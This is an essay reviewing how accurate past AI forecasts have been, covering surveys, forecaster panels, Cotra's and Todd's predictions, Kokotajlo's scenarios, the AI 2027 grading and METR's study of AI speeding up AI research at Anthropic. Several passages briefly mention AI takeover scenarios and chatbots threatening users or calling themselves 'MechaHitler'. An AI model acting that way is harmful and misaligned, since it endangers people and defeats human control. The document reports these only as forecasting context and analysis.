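Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios favours the experts by about 65 to 1. That would be strong evidence if the questions were independent, but better language models contributed to all four outcomes. If the average correlation between the questions is 0.5, the four carry about as much information as 1.6 independent ones, and the ratio falls to roughly 5 to 1.

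Even prediction market traders with much more information than the 2022 forecasters were unsure about the Olympiad. A copy of the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* from September 2024 or later shows a 45% chance of gold by the end of 2025. Google DeepMind had already reached the silver-medal standard by then, so the remaining step was much smaller than the one the 2022 forecasters had to predict.

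The same tournament's climate technology results are a reason not to credit the experts with too much insight. Both groups were too optimistic, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide removed from the air by machines, the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes a year, the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate technology. If so, anyone who prefers the experts' AI forecasts because of these results is betting partly that AI progress stays fast.

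Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two very simple rules, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. Many of the questions favoured these rules because they concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On the MATH benchmark, predicting no change would have done terribly. The result is therefore a poor guide to which method works best for AI, but anyone offering a forecast should at least be able to explain why it is better than extending the current trend.

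The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that these medians beat predicting no change, and no evidence that they beat extrapolating the trend. Taking the median removes much of the random error in individual forecasts, but it could not help on the AI questions because nearly everyone was wrong in the same direction.

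The organisers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust more, but they found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. Noise may partly explain this. If luck accounts for most of the difference between two people's scores on 38 questions, those scores will hardly correlate with anything, even if skilled forecasters do have different long-term views from less skilled ones. For now, neither optimists nor pessimists about AI risk can claim that the more accurate forecasters agree with them.

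The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, an even wider relative gap than on the Olympiad question. The two groups will score almost the same on this question unless Bostrom does affirm it, in which case the superforecasters will have made another very large error.

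### The AI Digest survey of 2025

AI Digest, a publication that explains AI progress, opened a survey in December 2024 about what would happen by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, AI Digest and the AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*) analysed the answers of 421 people. Most respondents had heard of the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or X posts, and the sample was not a cross-section of experts. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

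| Indicator | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
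| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Epoch AI concluded that the median forecast was mostly right about benchmarks, which now seems slightly generous. It originally reported an OSWorld result of 66.3% and called the forecast fairly close, but a correction raised the result to 72.6%, almost 13 points above the forecast. On the corrected figures, the median was very close on two tests, too low on two and too high on one.

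The two forecasts that came close, on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, also need some qualification. OpenAI announced its o3 model about a week after the survey opened, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Anyone who answered after that had already seen more than half of the year's rise. The RE-Bench result comes from five of its seven problems and one model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI thinks that newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher, which would make the forecast too low.

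Forecasters overestimated the top score on SWE-bench Verified by about seven points. Some argued that developers would train their models specifically for the benchmark, and others that scores rise quickly once they start to climb, so they guessed close to 90%. Epoch AI found both arguments sensible and could not fully explain why the score stopped at 81%. The median forecast for a single model was slightly higher than the 87% of problems that all models combined had solved at least once in Epoch AI's own tests.

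The opposite happened with Cybench. Many respondents did not extrapolate from the existing trend and said only that the test looked hard. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that suggested their models could help hackers, so the forecast depended on both what AI could do and what companies would disclose.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Respondents doubted that models could give novices much useful help with such weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.26, no better than answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category from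 its framework. The outcomes depended on OpenAI's decisions about its own rules, so these questions test AI progress less directly than benchmarks do.

The largest miss was revenue, where the result was almost twice the forecast. This was partly because the survey gave a starting value of $4.7 billion, based on an August figure for OpenAI, when the true value at the end of 2024 was probably about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Respondents underestimated this growth even though, as a group, they expected unusually fast AI progress. They also overestimated how much the public would worry about AI.

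Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 generally predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The group with later dates was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A year of benchmark results did not show which group was right about HLMI.

### The LEAP panel

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started a more regular test, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the paper that launched it, describes a plan to track the beliefs of all three groups every month. Most of the panel's questions concern 2030 or 2040. Several forecasts for 2026 already look too low, though the year has not ended.

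FrontierMath is the clearest case. In the panel's early surveys, only 23% of experts and 6% of the public predicted that AI would have essentially mastered the test by the end of 2030. Panel member Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, was more optimistic than most and forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. FrontierMath gained a harder fourth tier in the summer of 2025, so this comparison assumes that the scores and forecasts both refer to the original three tiers.

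LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, gives a more ambiguous result. In a late 2025 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than predicted.

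However, a reader pointed out that this score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. Each problem is worth nearly seven percentage points, so the experts' forecast of 14% amounted to a guess that some model would solve two. Todd gives a higher best score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems if that set also had 15. The organisers change the problems every quarter, and the question resolves on the best score from any set, so an unusually easy set could raise the final result but a hard one could not lower it.

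LEAP also asked about the longest METR time horizon at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, compared with 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. This exceeded the public's median and was close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left. METR's tasks could barely measure this model, so the figure is less exact than it looks.

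This was one of the few AI questions on which superforecasters expected faster progress than experts. They expected AI to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2028, while experts expected it in 2030 and the public in 2037. If horizons double every four months, one of 3 hours 6 minutes would reach eight hours in less than six months. The superforecasters seem likely to be closer, although their forecast also looks slow. They may be cautious about AI only on some questions, or they may have adjusted after earlier mistakes.

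### Has almost everyone underestimated progress?

Looking back over the 18 months to October 2026, Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and that experts also underestimated it. He thinks only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and not by much. If they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

Todd includes his own forecasts. Of those he made for LEAP, three remain within his ranges, and the two clear misses, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were far too low. He expected a six-hour METR horizon by the end of 2026 and thinks this is on track. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's forecast for leading AI companies was $225 billion, which he now thinks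 may be too high.

The strongest evidence for Todd's view comes from mathematics. The AI researchers who answered the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd himself gave only a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd thinks the solution is probably correct, but mathematicians have not yet validated it. Even without it, the Olympiad and FrontierMath results show that forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics by years.

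Todd's generalisation is much weaker outside mathematics and revenue. The AI Digest respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and public concern about technology. Metaculus overestimated scores on MATH in 2023, and Hypermind's forecasters overestimated how well AI would cope with altered images in 2022, although both cases fall outside his 18-month period. Eight of the nine failed predictions in jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions* also expected faster progress than occurred, and many of them came from people who do not run AI companies. These predictions are enough to show that "almost everyone" is not literally true, though such bold public statements don't represent ordinary opinion.

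Todd's defence of company leaders is also rather generous. If something is predicted to take six months and takes 18, it has taken three times as long as forecast. Simon's chess prediction took four times as long, which is only a little worse by that standard. The rule might still help in interpreting a chief executive's claims about the next product, but it hasn't been tested on claims about AGI or superintelligence, where an error of a factor of three would matter most.

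In 2025, Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have had large effects on GDP or employment by now. This shows that people did not underestimate AI in every respect. But it doesn't help much in deciding which forecaster to trust, because someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2060 could both have predicted a normal economy in 2026, and simply assuming no change would also have given the right answer.

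Smaller economic measures have moved faster than expected. Most forecasters on the panel thought AI would assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, about the same share as a year earlier, but the actual figure was 5.7%. More demanding questions have not yet resolved. LEAP's median expert expects US white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if earlier trends continued.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

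Ajeya Cotra, whose compute model gave dates that now look too late, came third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey. She writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she nevertheless made the opposite mistake on benchmarks, overestimating scores on every benchmark in the survey except FrontierMath. She forecast revenue of about $17 billion, close to the group's median and far below the result. She was therefore too optimistic about test scores and too pessimistic about sales, which fits neither the view that AI is overhyped nor Todd's reply to it.

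In January 2026 Cotra published ten new forecasts about whether AI could do particular tasks by the end of the year. She gave about an 80% chance to each of five tasks and about 20% to each of five harder ones. In August she reviewed the forecasts in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with two AI models doing much of the checking.

| Task | Probability | Status in mid-August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Done |
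| Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Done; several systems earned full marks |
| Make a simple story game with two hours of play | 80% | Probably possible |
| Make a coherent four-minute video | 80% | Not yet, but on track |
| Organise a child's birthday party | 80% | Unclear |
| Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science | 20% | Ambiguous |
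| Match a top player at a new strategy game | 20% | Not done |
| Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | 20% | Not done, but possible by December |
| Make an excellent story game, such as a text adventure with ten hours of play | 20% | Not done |
| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Far off |

Cotra first considered her forecast about the mathematics paper a clear miss, because AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. Others objected that the agents could not explain their results well enough to write the paper. She now says that AI has met the forecast in spirit, since she had been thinking mainly about the mathematics.

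She concludes that AI is reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she predicted. The table supports that less clearly than she suggests. Someone who gives tasks an 80% chance by December should expect AI to complete many of them well before then. If her forecasts were accurate and the chance of success were the same every month, AI should have completed about three of the five easier tasks and 0.6 of the five harder ones by mid-August. It actually completed two or three of the easier tasks and at most one of the harder ones, which is close to those expected counts.

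Cotra could reply that the chance of success should rise during the year as models improve, so most successes should come late. Three successes by August would then suggest faster progress. Ten tasks are too few to distinguish the two interpretations. She also warns that she chose tasks that are easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

Her numerical forecasts look more clearly like underestimates. She expected the longest METR 50% horizon to rise from under five hours in January to 24 hours at the end of 2026. By early March she considered this too conservative, although METR could not confirm a horizon that long with the tasks it had at the time. She also forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annualised revenue of $110 billion in December, and two of those companies together had nearly reached that amount by July.

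Cotra did not automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme events after seeing these results. In January she had given a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Her restraint seems right, because playing Pokémon well does not show that an AI can run a laboratory.

### Why forecasters missed

Some of the errors came from drawing a straight line through percentages. Test scores usually rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. A simple model of that pattern is

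s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where s is the score at time t, k sets the speed and m is the time at which the score reaches 50%. Under this model the odds of a correct answer, s/(1 − s), grow by the same factor every year. Suppose a score rises from 10% to 20% in one year. The odds have gone from 1 to 9 up to 1 to 4, a factor of 2.25, and the two methods soon give very different forecasts:

| Method | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
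|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Odds grow 2.25-fold a year | 10% | 20% | 36% | 56% | 74% | 86% |

Todd says he made this mistake in 2025, when he did not fully appreciate that going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. When a test is new and scores are very low, a gain of a couple of percentage points looks trivial, and forecasters who think in percentage points will expect the next gain to be trivial too.

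Forecasters still need judgment to use the better curve. On FrontierMath, the best score was 2% before o3, 24% just after its announcement and 40.7% at the end of 2025. If the odds keep growing at the rate implied by the rise from 24% to 40.7%, the score reaches about 60% by the end of 2026. Measuring the growth from 2% instead gives about 96%. The September score of 94% is close to the second figure, but at the end of 2025 a careful forecaster could have argued that o3 was a one-off jump. The curve also assumes that perfect scores are possible. If a test contains faulty questions, scores will level off below 100%, and forecasters who expect a rapid rise to near-perfect scores will overshoot, as they did on SWE-bench Verified.

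Another error was to expect progress to slow to its earlier pace. AI capabilities began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last. Todd often chose a value halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, and his forecasts were too low because the fast trend continued. The choice was reasonable at the time, and his forecasts would have been too high if progress had slowed. The same assumption is harder to defend after another year of fast progress.

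LEAP's forecast of the METR horizon seems to contain that assumption. To grow from 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026 to 3.4 hours at the end of the year, the horizon would have to double about every seven months. That is close to the average METR originally found for 2019 to 2025, and much slower than the pace since 2024. Doubling every four months would give about 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of six. Many panelists may have been following the old average without saying so, or may simply have guessed that the horizon would roughly double.

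A forecaster can also predict a score correctly and misjudge its consequences. The AI Digest respondents got RE-Bench almost exactly right, but the result does not mean AI could do 110% of a researcher's job. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench problems are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. The error in the revenue forecasts also does not prove that AI was more useful than the tests suggested, because some customers are paying for experiments that may not raise their output.

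People who agree about the next year's benchmark scores can therefore disagree by decades about AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who expects AGI to take several decades. They disagree mainly about how much benchmark progress reflects AI's ability to do real work. Results from 2026 partly support each view. Todd had expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original ideas, but in mathematics the gap was smaller than he thought. On Cotra's list, AI earned full marks at the Olympiad but was far from being able to organise a wedding.

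## How closely has progress followed detailed scenarios such as AI 2027?

Unlike a benchmark forecast, a scenario has to describe what happens after the score rises. Three detailed scenarios are well known and old enough to check. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote one in 2021, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote another in 2024, and Kokotajlo and four colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Events have followed Kokotajlo's two scenarios fairly closely, although they have mostly moved more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted. Its boldest claims are about 2027, so nobody can check them yet.

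### Why a plausible story is improbable

Kokotajlo (2021) built his first scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, by writing a history of 2022, assuming it had happened, writing 2023 on that basis, and continuing year by year to 2026. He claimed only that he knew of no equally detailed story that was clearly more plausible, and he expected reality to diverge from his quickly.

He was right to expect that. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰). With 35 steps at 90% each, the chance is 2.5%. Extra detail makes a story easier to picture and so more convincing, but it can only lower the probability that everything in it comes true.

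A scenario is therefore almost certain to be false as a whole, so a useful score has to be based on its separate claims. This is a little unfair to the author, because the claims about 2025 were based on a version of 2024 that differed somewhat from what happened. But it can also make the author look too accurate, since they can fill the story with safe predictions.

Interviewed by Collier (2026) for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo accepted that a full story is much less likely to be true than a few targeted claims. He still thinks the exercise is worthwhile, because writing out each step can show forecasters that a future they had dismissed makes sense, or that one they had expected is incoherent.

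### Kokotajlo's story of 2022 to 2026

Kokotajlo published the essay in August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT. These are some of its clearer hits and misses:

| Year in the story | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Chatbots are fun to talk to but erratic, and people pay for them | Right |
| 2023 | Hype is enormous, and revenue repays training costs within about a year | Roughly right; OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $2 billion |
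| 2024 | New factories ease the shortage of chips | Wrong; the shortage got worse |
| 2024 | AI-written propaganda spreads widely | Mostly wrong, though hard to measure |
| 2025 | Developers get better answers by running models for longer, not by making them bigger | Right |
| 2025 | AI matches experts at the board game Diplomacy, and that technology leads to useful agents | Wrong; Diplomacy came in 2022, and agents came from training on code, mathematics and web research |
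| 2026 | AI assistants do valuable work, without a visible effect on world economic growth | Right so far |
| 2026 | The internet splits into political territories, each with its own AI and censorship | Wrong |

Some of the misses were only about timing. Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in 2024, but it did so in 2022. Other misses came from details that a shorter forecast would have left out. For example, the essay mentions "Harris' election" in 2024. Kamala Harris did become a candidate that year, which few people would have expected in 2021, but she lost.

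*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a forum post, offers a more systematic check by grading 35 predictions for the first three years. It marks seven of nine as fully correct for 2022, five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024. Altogether, 19 were correct, nine were ambiguous or partly correct and seven were wrong. The share of fully correct predictions fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect if each year's predictions build on the mistakes of the last.

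Kokotajlo was also right about some outcomes for partly wrong reasons. He borrowed Cotra's assumptions about computing costs and sped them up by about half. He expected better algorithms to make training a giant model ten times cheaper between 2020 and 2025, and better hardware to make it ten times cheaper again. At the rates Epoch AI later measured, five years of algorithmic progress would make training about 240 times cheaper, and five years of hardware progress would make it at least 4.5 times cheaper. He greatly underestimated the gains from algorithms, as Cotra did, and probably overestimated those from hardware. His story still matched events well, partly because few of its predictions depend on the exact cost.

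The good record of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is weaker support for *AI 2027* than it first appears. In a later comment on the essay, Kokotajlo said he had an unfinished draft for 2027 in which AI takes over the world, but he stopped before that point because he found it difficult to write. The published essay therefore ends before the extraordinary events begin, and most of its readers never saw the prediction that would have been hardest to believe. Many other people wrote in 2021 about the future of AI, and this essay is famous largely because it turned out well. Kokotajlo anticipated this objection and gave a fair answer, challenging critics to produce something from 2021 that was just as detailed and more accurate.

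### "Situational Awareness"

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that predicted AGI by 2027. Most of its important claims can't be checked yet. The AGI prediction runs to the end of 2027, and a miss would be hard to score because Aschenbrenner called that date "strikingly plausible" without giving a probability. He predicted trillion-dollar computing clusters for the end of the decade.

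The claim that AI would outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026 can now be checked. It is true of examinations, since several systems earned full marks at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, but doubtful for ordinary work. When Cotra reviewed her own forecasts in August, she judged that AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding, which plenty of graduates could do. The claim is about half right, though a more specific one would have been easier to judge.

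Aschenbrenner also argued that the United States and China would inevitably race each other to AGI. *How did Leo do?* (2026), a forum post that checks his essay as of March 2026, at first gave this claim little attention. Commenters on another copy of the post, *How did Leopold do?*, objected that the race was central to his argument and that China was hardly taking part. One said that Chinese spending on AI seemed tiny next to American spending, and that the Chinese government had discouraged or delayed imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to help the Chinese chip maker Huawei. A government racing towards AGI would presumably want the best chips it could get. The commenter acknowledged not having full figures, but the evidence so far counts against Aschenbrenner's prediction about China.

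The post is a rough guide at best. Anthropic's model Claude did most of the analysis, and a reader disputed the post's figure for Anthropic's revenue.

### *AI 2027* and its authors' expectations

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. In 2025 it releases AI agents that are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in use, and it trains a model that is especially good at helping with AI research. During 2026 the model speeds up the company's work. In 2027 OpenBrain goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence, because each generation of AI helps build the next one faster. The story then splits into two endings, in one of which AI kills humanity by mid-2030.

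The AI 2027 scenario was the path Kokotajlo thought most likely, but it was faster than its authors' median expectations. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the co-authors, Kokotajlo's own median moved later, to 2028, during the writing, and others on the team had later dates. The post suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning about four-fifths of the possibilities were slower. FutureSearch's *AI 2027* says that its forecasters, who helped estimate when superhuman coders would arrive, also put less weight on an early date than the main team did.

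The authors should therefore have expected progress to be slower than in the scenario, and most of them would have been mildly surprised if it had kept pace. If progress runs at two-thirds of the scenario's speed, that is only weak evidence for or against their forecasting.

### How the pace multiplier works

In February 2026 the authors published AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), which measures how far reality has lagged. For a single indicator, the idea is

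pace = months the scenario took to reach a value / months reality took to reach it

OpenAI's market valuation, for example, was $300 billion when *AI 2027* appeared on 3 April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, about two months later. OpenAI was worth that much in October, after about six months, which is 2/6, or 0.33, of the scenario's pace. This figure is imprecise because the dates are coarse, and counting to the end of June instead of the beginning gives almost 0.5.

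The project combined its indicators into an overall pace of about 65% of the scenario's. In the scenario, coding is fully automated around January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% speed, this would take 21/0.65 ≈ 32 months, until December 2027, and superintelligence would move from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. The project also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so it moved the whole period later again, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

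The overall figure hides large differences:

| Indicator | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Progress fell short of the forecast most clearly on SWE-bench Verified. The best score started at 72% and had risen by only about a fifth of the expected amount by the middle of the year. It finished 2025 at 80.9%, still below the forecast for June.

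Revenue has stayed slightly ahead of the scenario, in which the leading company, OpenBrain, reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue in 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI above $40 billion in August, three times its level a year earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic together had already passed $100 billion in July, according to Todd, which implies nearly $60 billion for Anthropic. By September the leading company was therefore ahead of the scenario, but it was Anthropic rather than OpenAI, the company most readers had associated with OpenBrain.

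Later estimates of the overall pace were higher, at a preliminary 75% in July and 70% to 90% in August. On the simple calculation, the August range would mean that coding is automated between March and October 2027.

Progress will almost certainly fall short of one AI 2027 marker for the end of 2026. In a typical path from the scenario's original model, AI can complete coding tasks that take people about three working weeks, or 120 hours, with 80% reliability by December. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview at that reliability was about three hours in May. Reaching 120 hours by the end of the year would take more than five doublings, one every six or seven weeks.

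### Objections to the grade

The AI Futures Project graded its own work, which required many judgements. For example, the time horizon graph it shared in 2025 contained an error. AI's 80% time horizon was advancing at 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the underlying model. To its credit, the project published both numbers, but it described time horizons as on pace. An independent grader might have chosen 0.66 because it measures progress against the graph readers saw.

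The written predictions leave even more room for interpretation. AI 2027 says that 2025 brings no further incidents as extreme as Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatening its users in 2023. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote had excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoked, and the authors couldn't decide whether the Grok incident counted. They also conceded that one passage they graded as accurate, on how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true when they published it. A reader asked how they could grade the leading company's advantage without saying which company was in the lead.

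How the predictions are weighted matters more than any of these. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, and those were mostly on schedule. The authors averaged within each category first, so that computing power counted once, and got 58% to 66% depending on the version of the calculation. Averaging all the predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. If the seven computing power predictions were exactly on pace, a mean of 75% implies that the other eight averaged only 53%.

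The authors' choice seems right, because they were uncertain mainly about what AI could do with a given amount of computing power, and buying chips doesn't resolve that. But it is a judgment call, and it moves the dates by about a year. The simple calculation puts full automation of coding in April 2028 if progress is 58%, and in May 2027 if it is 84%.

Other critics reject the scenario itself. Gary Marcus called it a work of fiction, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, said more specifically that AI would need many more practical skills for such a scenario to happen, and that the "enormous inertia" of the real world would delay complete social change. His objection is a good reason to doubt the scenario's later claims about factories and armies. It applies less to the crucial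 step in 2027, which takes place inside a company eager to use its own AI.

Observer (2026) instead criticized the scenario for not predicting economic disruption until late 2026, although young professionals were already having trouble finding work. It cited an unemployment rate of 5.7% among recent American graduates at the end of 2025, compared with 4.4% overall. It is unclear from these figures how much of the gap AI caused, so they are weak evidence against the scenario.

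The most important objection is that someone who expected existing trends to flatten out after 2026 could have written much the same first half. *AI 2027* differs from such a forecast in claiming that AI will greatly accelerate its own development.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In February 2026, AI's effect on the speed of software research was one of the indicators on which progress was behind AI 2027. The scenario has AI making this research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. A controlled trial by METR had found that experienced open-source programmers took longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. In a newer survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated a median twofold gain in their coding speed, but people are poor judges of this, and the programmers in METR's trial had also thought the tools were making them faster.

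METR published much better evidence on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on an index that combines many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's summary that Anthropic had made about two years of progress in one.

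METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the current acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If so, AI supplies about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which on its own would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as the old rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other factors probably mattered more than AI in late 2025.

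The 1.9 estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Lorica reports that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement in real work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison.

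The acceleration also depends on models that the public can't test. thezvi concedes that the released models alone are consistent with one jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Anthropic's estimate in its Haiku 5.5 documentation was 1.7, and the figure rose to 1.9 when METR added newer internal models.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster too. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement for the most important finding on the subject.

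Employees gave much higher numbers. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. They may not even conflict with the smaller figure, because a company's overall speed depends on the work that AI doesn't help with. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

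overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

With f at one half and s at 12, the result is 1.85. However large s gets, the result stays below 2. In this example, going faster would require speeding up the other half of the work, such as choosing which experiments to run or waiting for them to finish.

Whether a limit like this will slow Anthropic down is therefore crucial for *AI 2027*. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind several times about the possible obstacles, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. It also said those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold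 for automated research.

The evidence from other companies is weaker. *2027*, a personal newsletter by therandomarchivist, reports that OpenAI rated its model Astra 6.2 "High" for self-improvement in November, and that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors AI was already speeding up the training and release of models. Both companies were describing their own products, and no outsider has examined either claim as METR did at Anthropic.

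The METR report moved real progress on this indicator from behind the scenario to ahead of it. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes Eli Lifland's conclusion that, if METR is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Reality would then have taken 18 months to reach what took 23 in the scenario, about 1.3 times the scenario's pace. The speed surprised even Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, who had given only about a 4% chance to benchmark trends accelerating as they did.

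This doesn't yet confirm the feedback loop. A laboratory that doubles its speed and stays there will do four years of work in two, but the scenario depends on the speed-up continuing to grow throughout 2027. In October 2026, Anthropic's researchers were still using AI mainly as an assistant. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part, but concluded, according to McCandlish's summary, that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

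## Why do the forecast dates keep moving, and could AGI arrive without agreement that it has?

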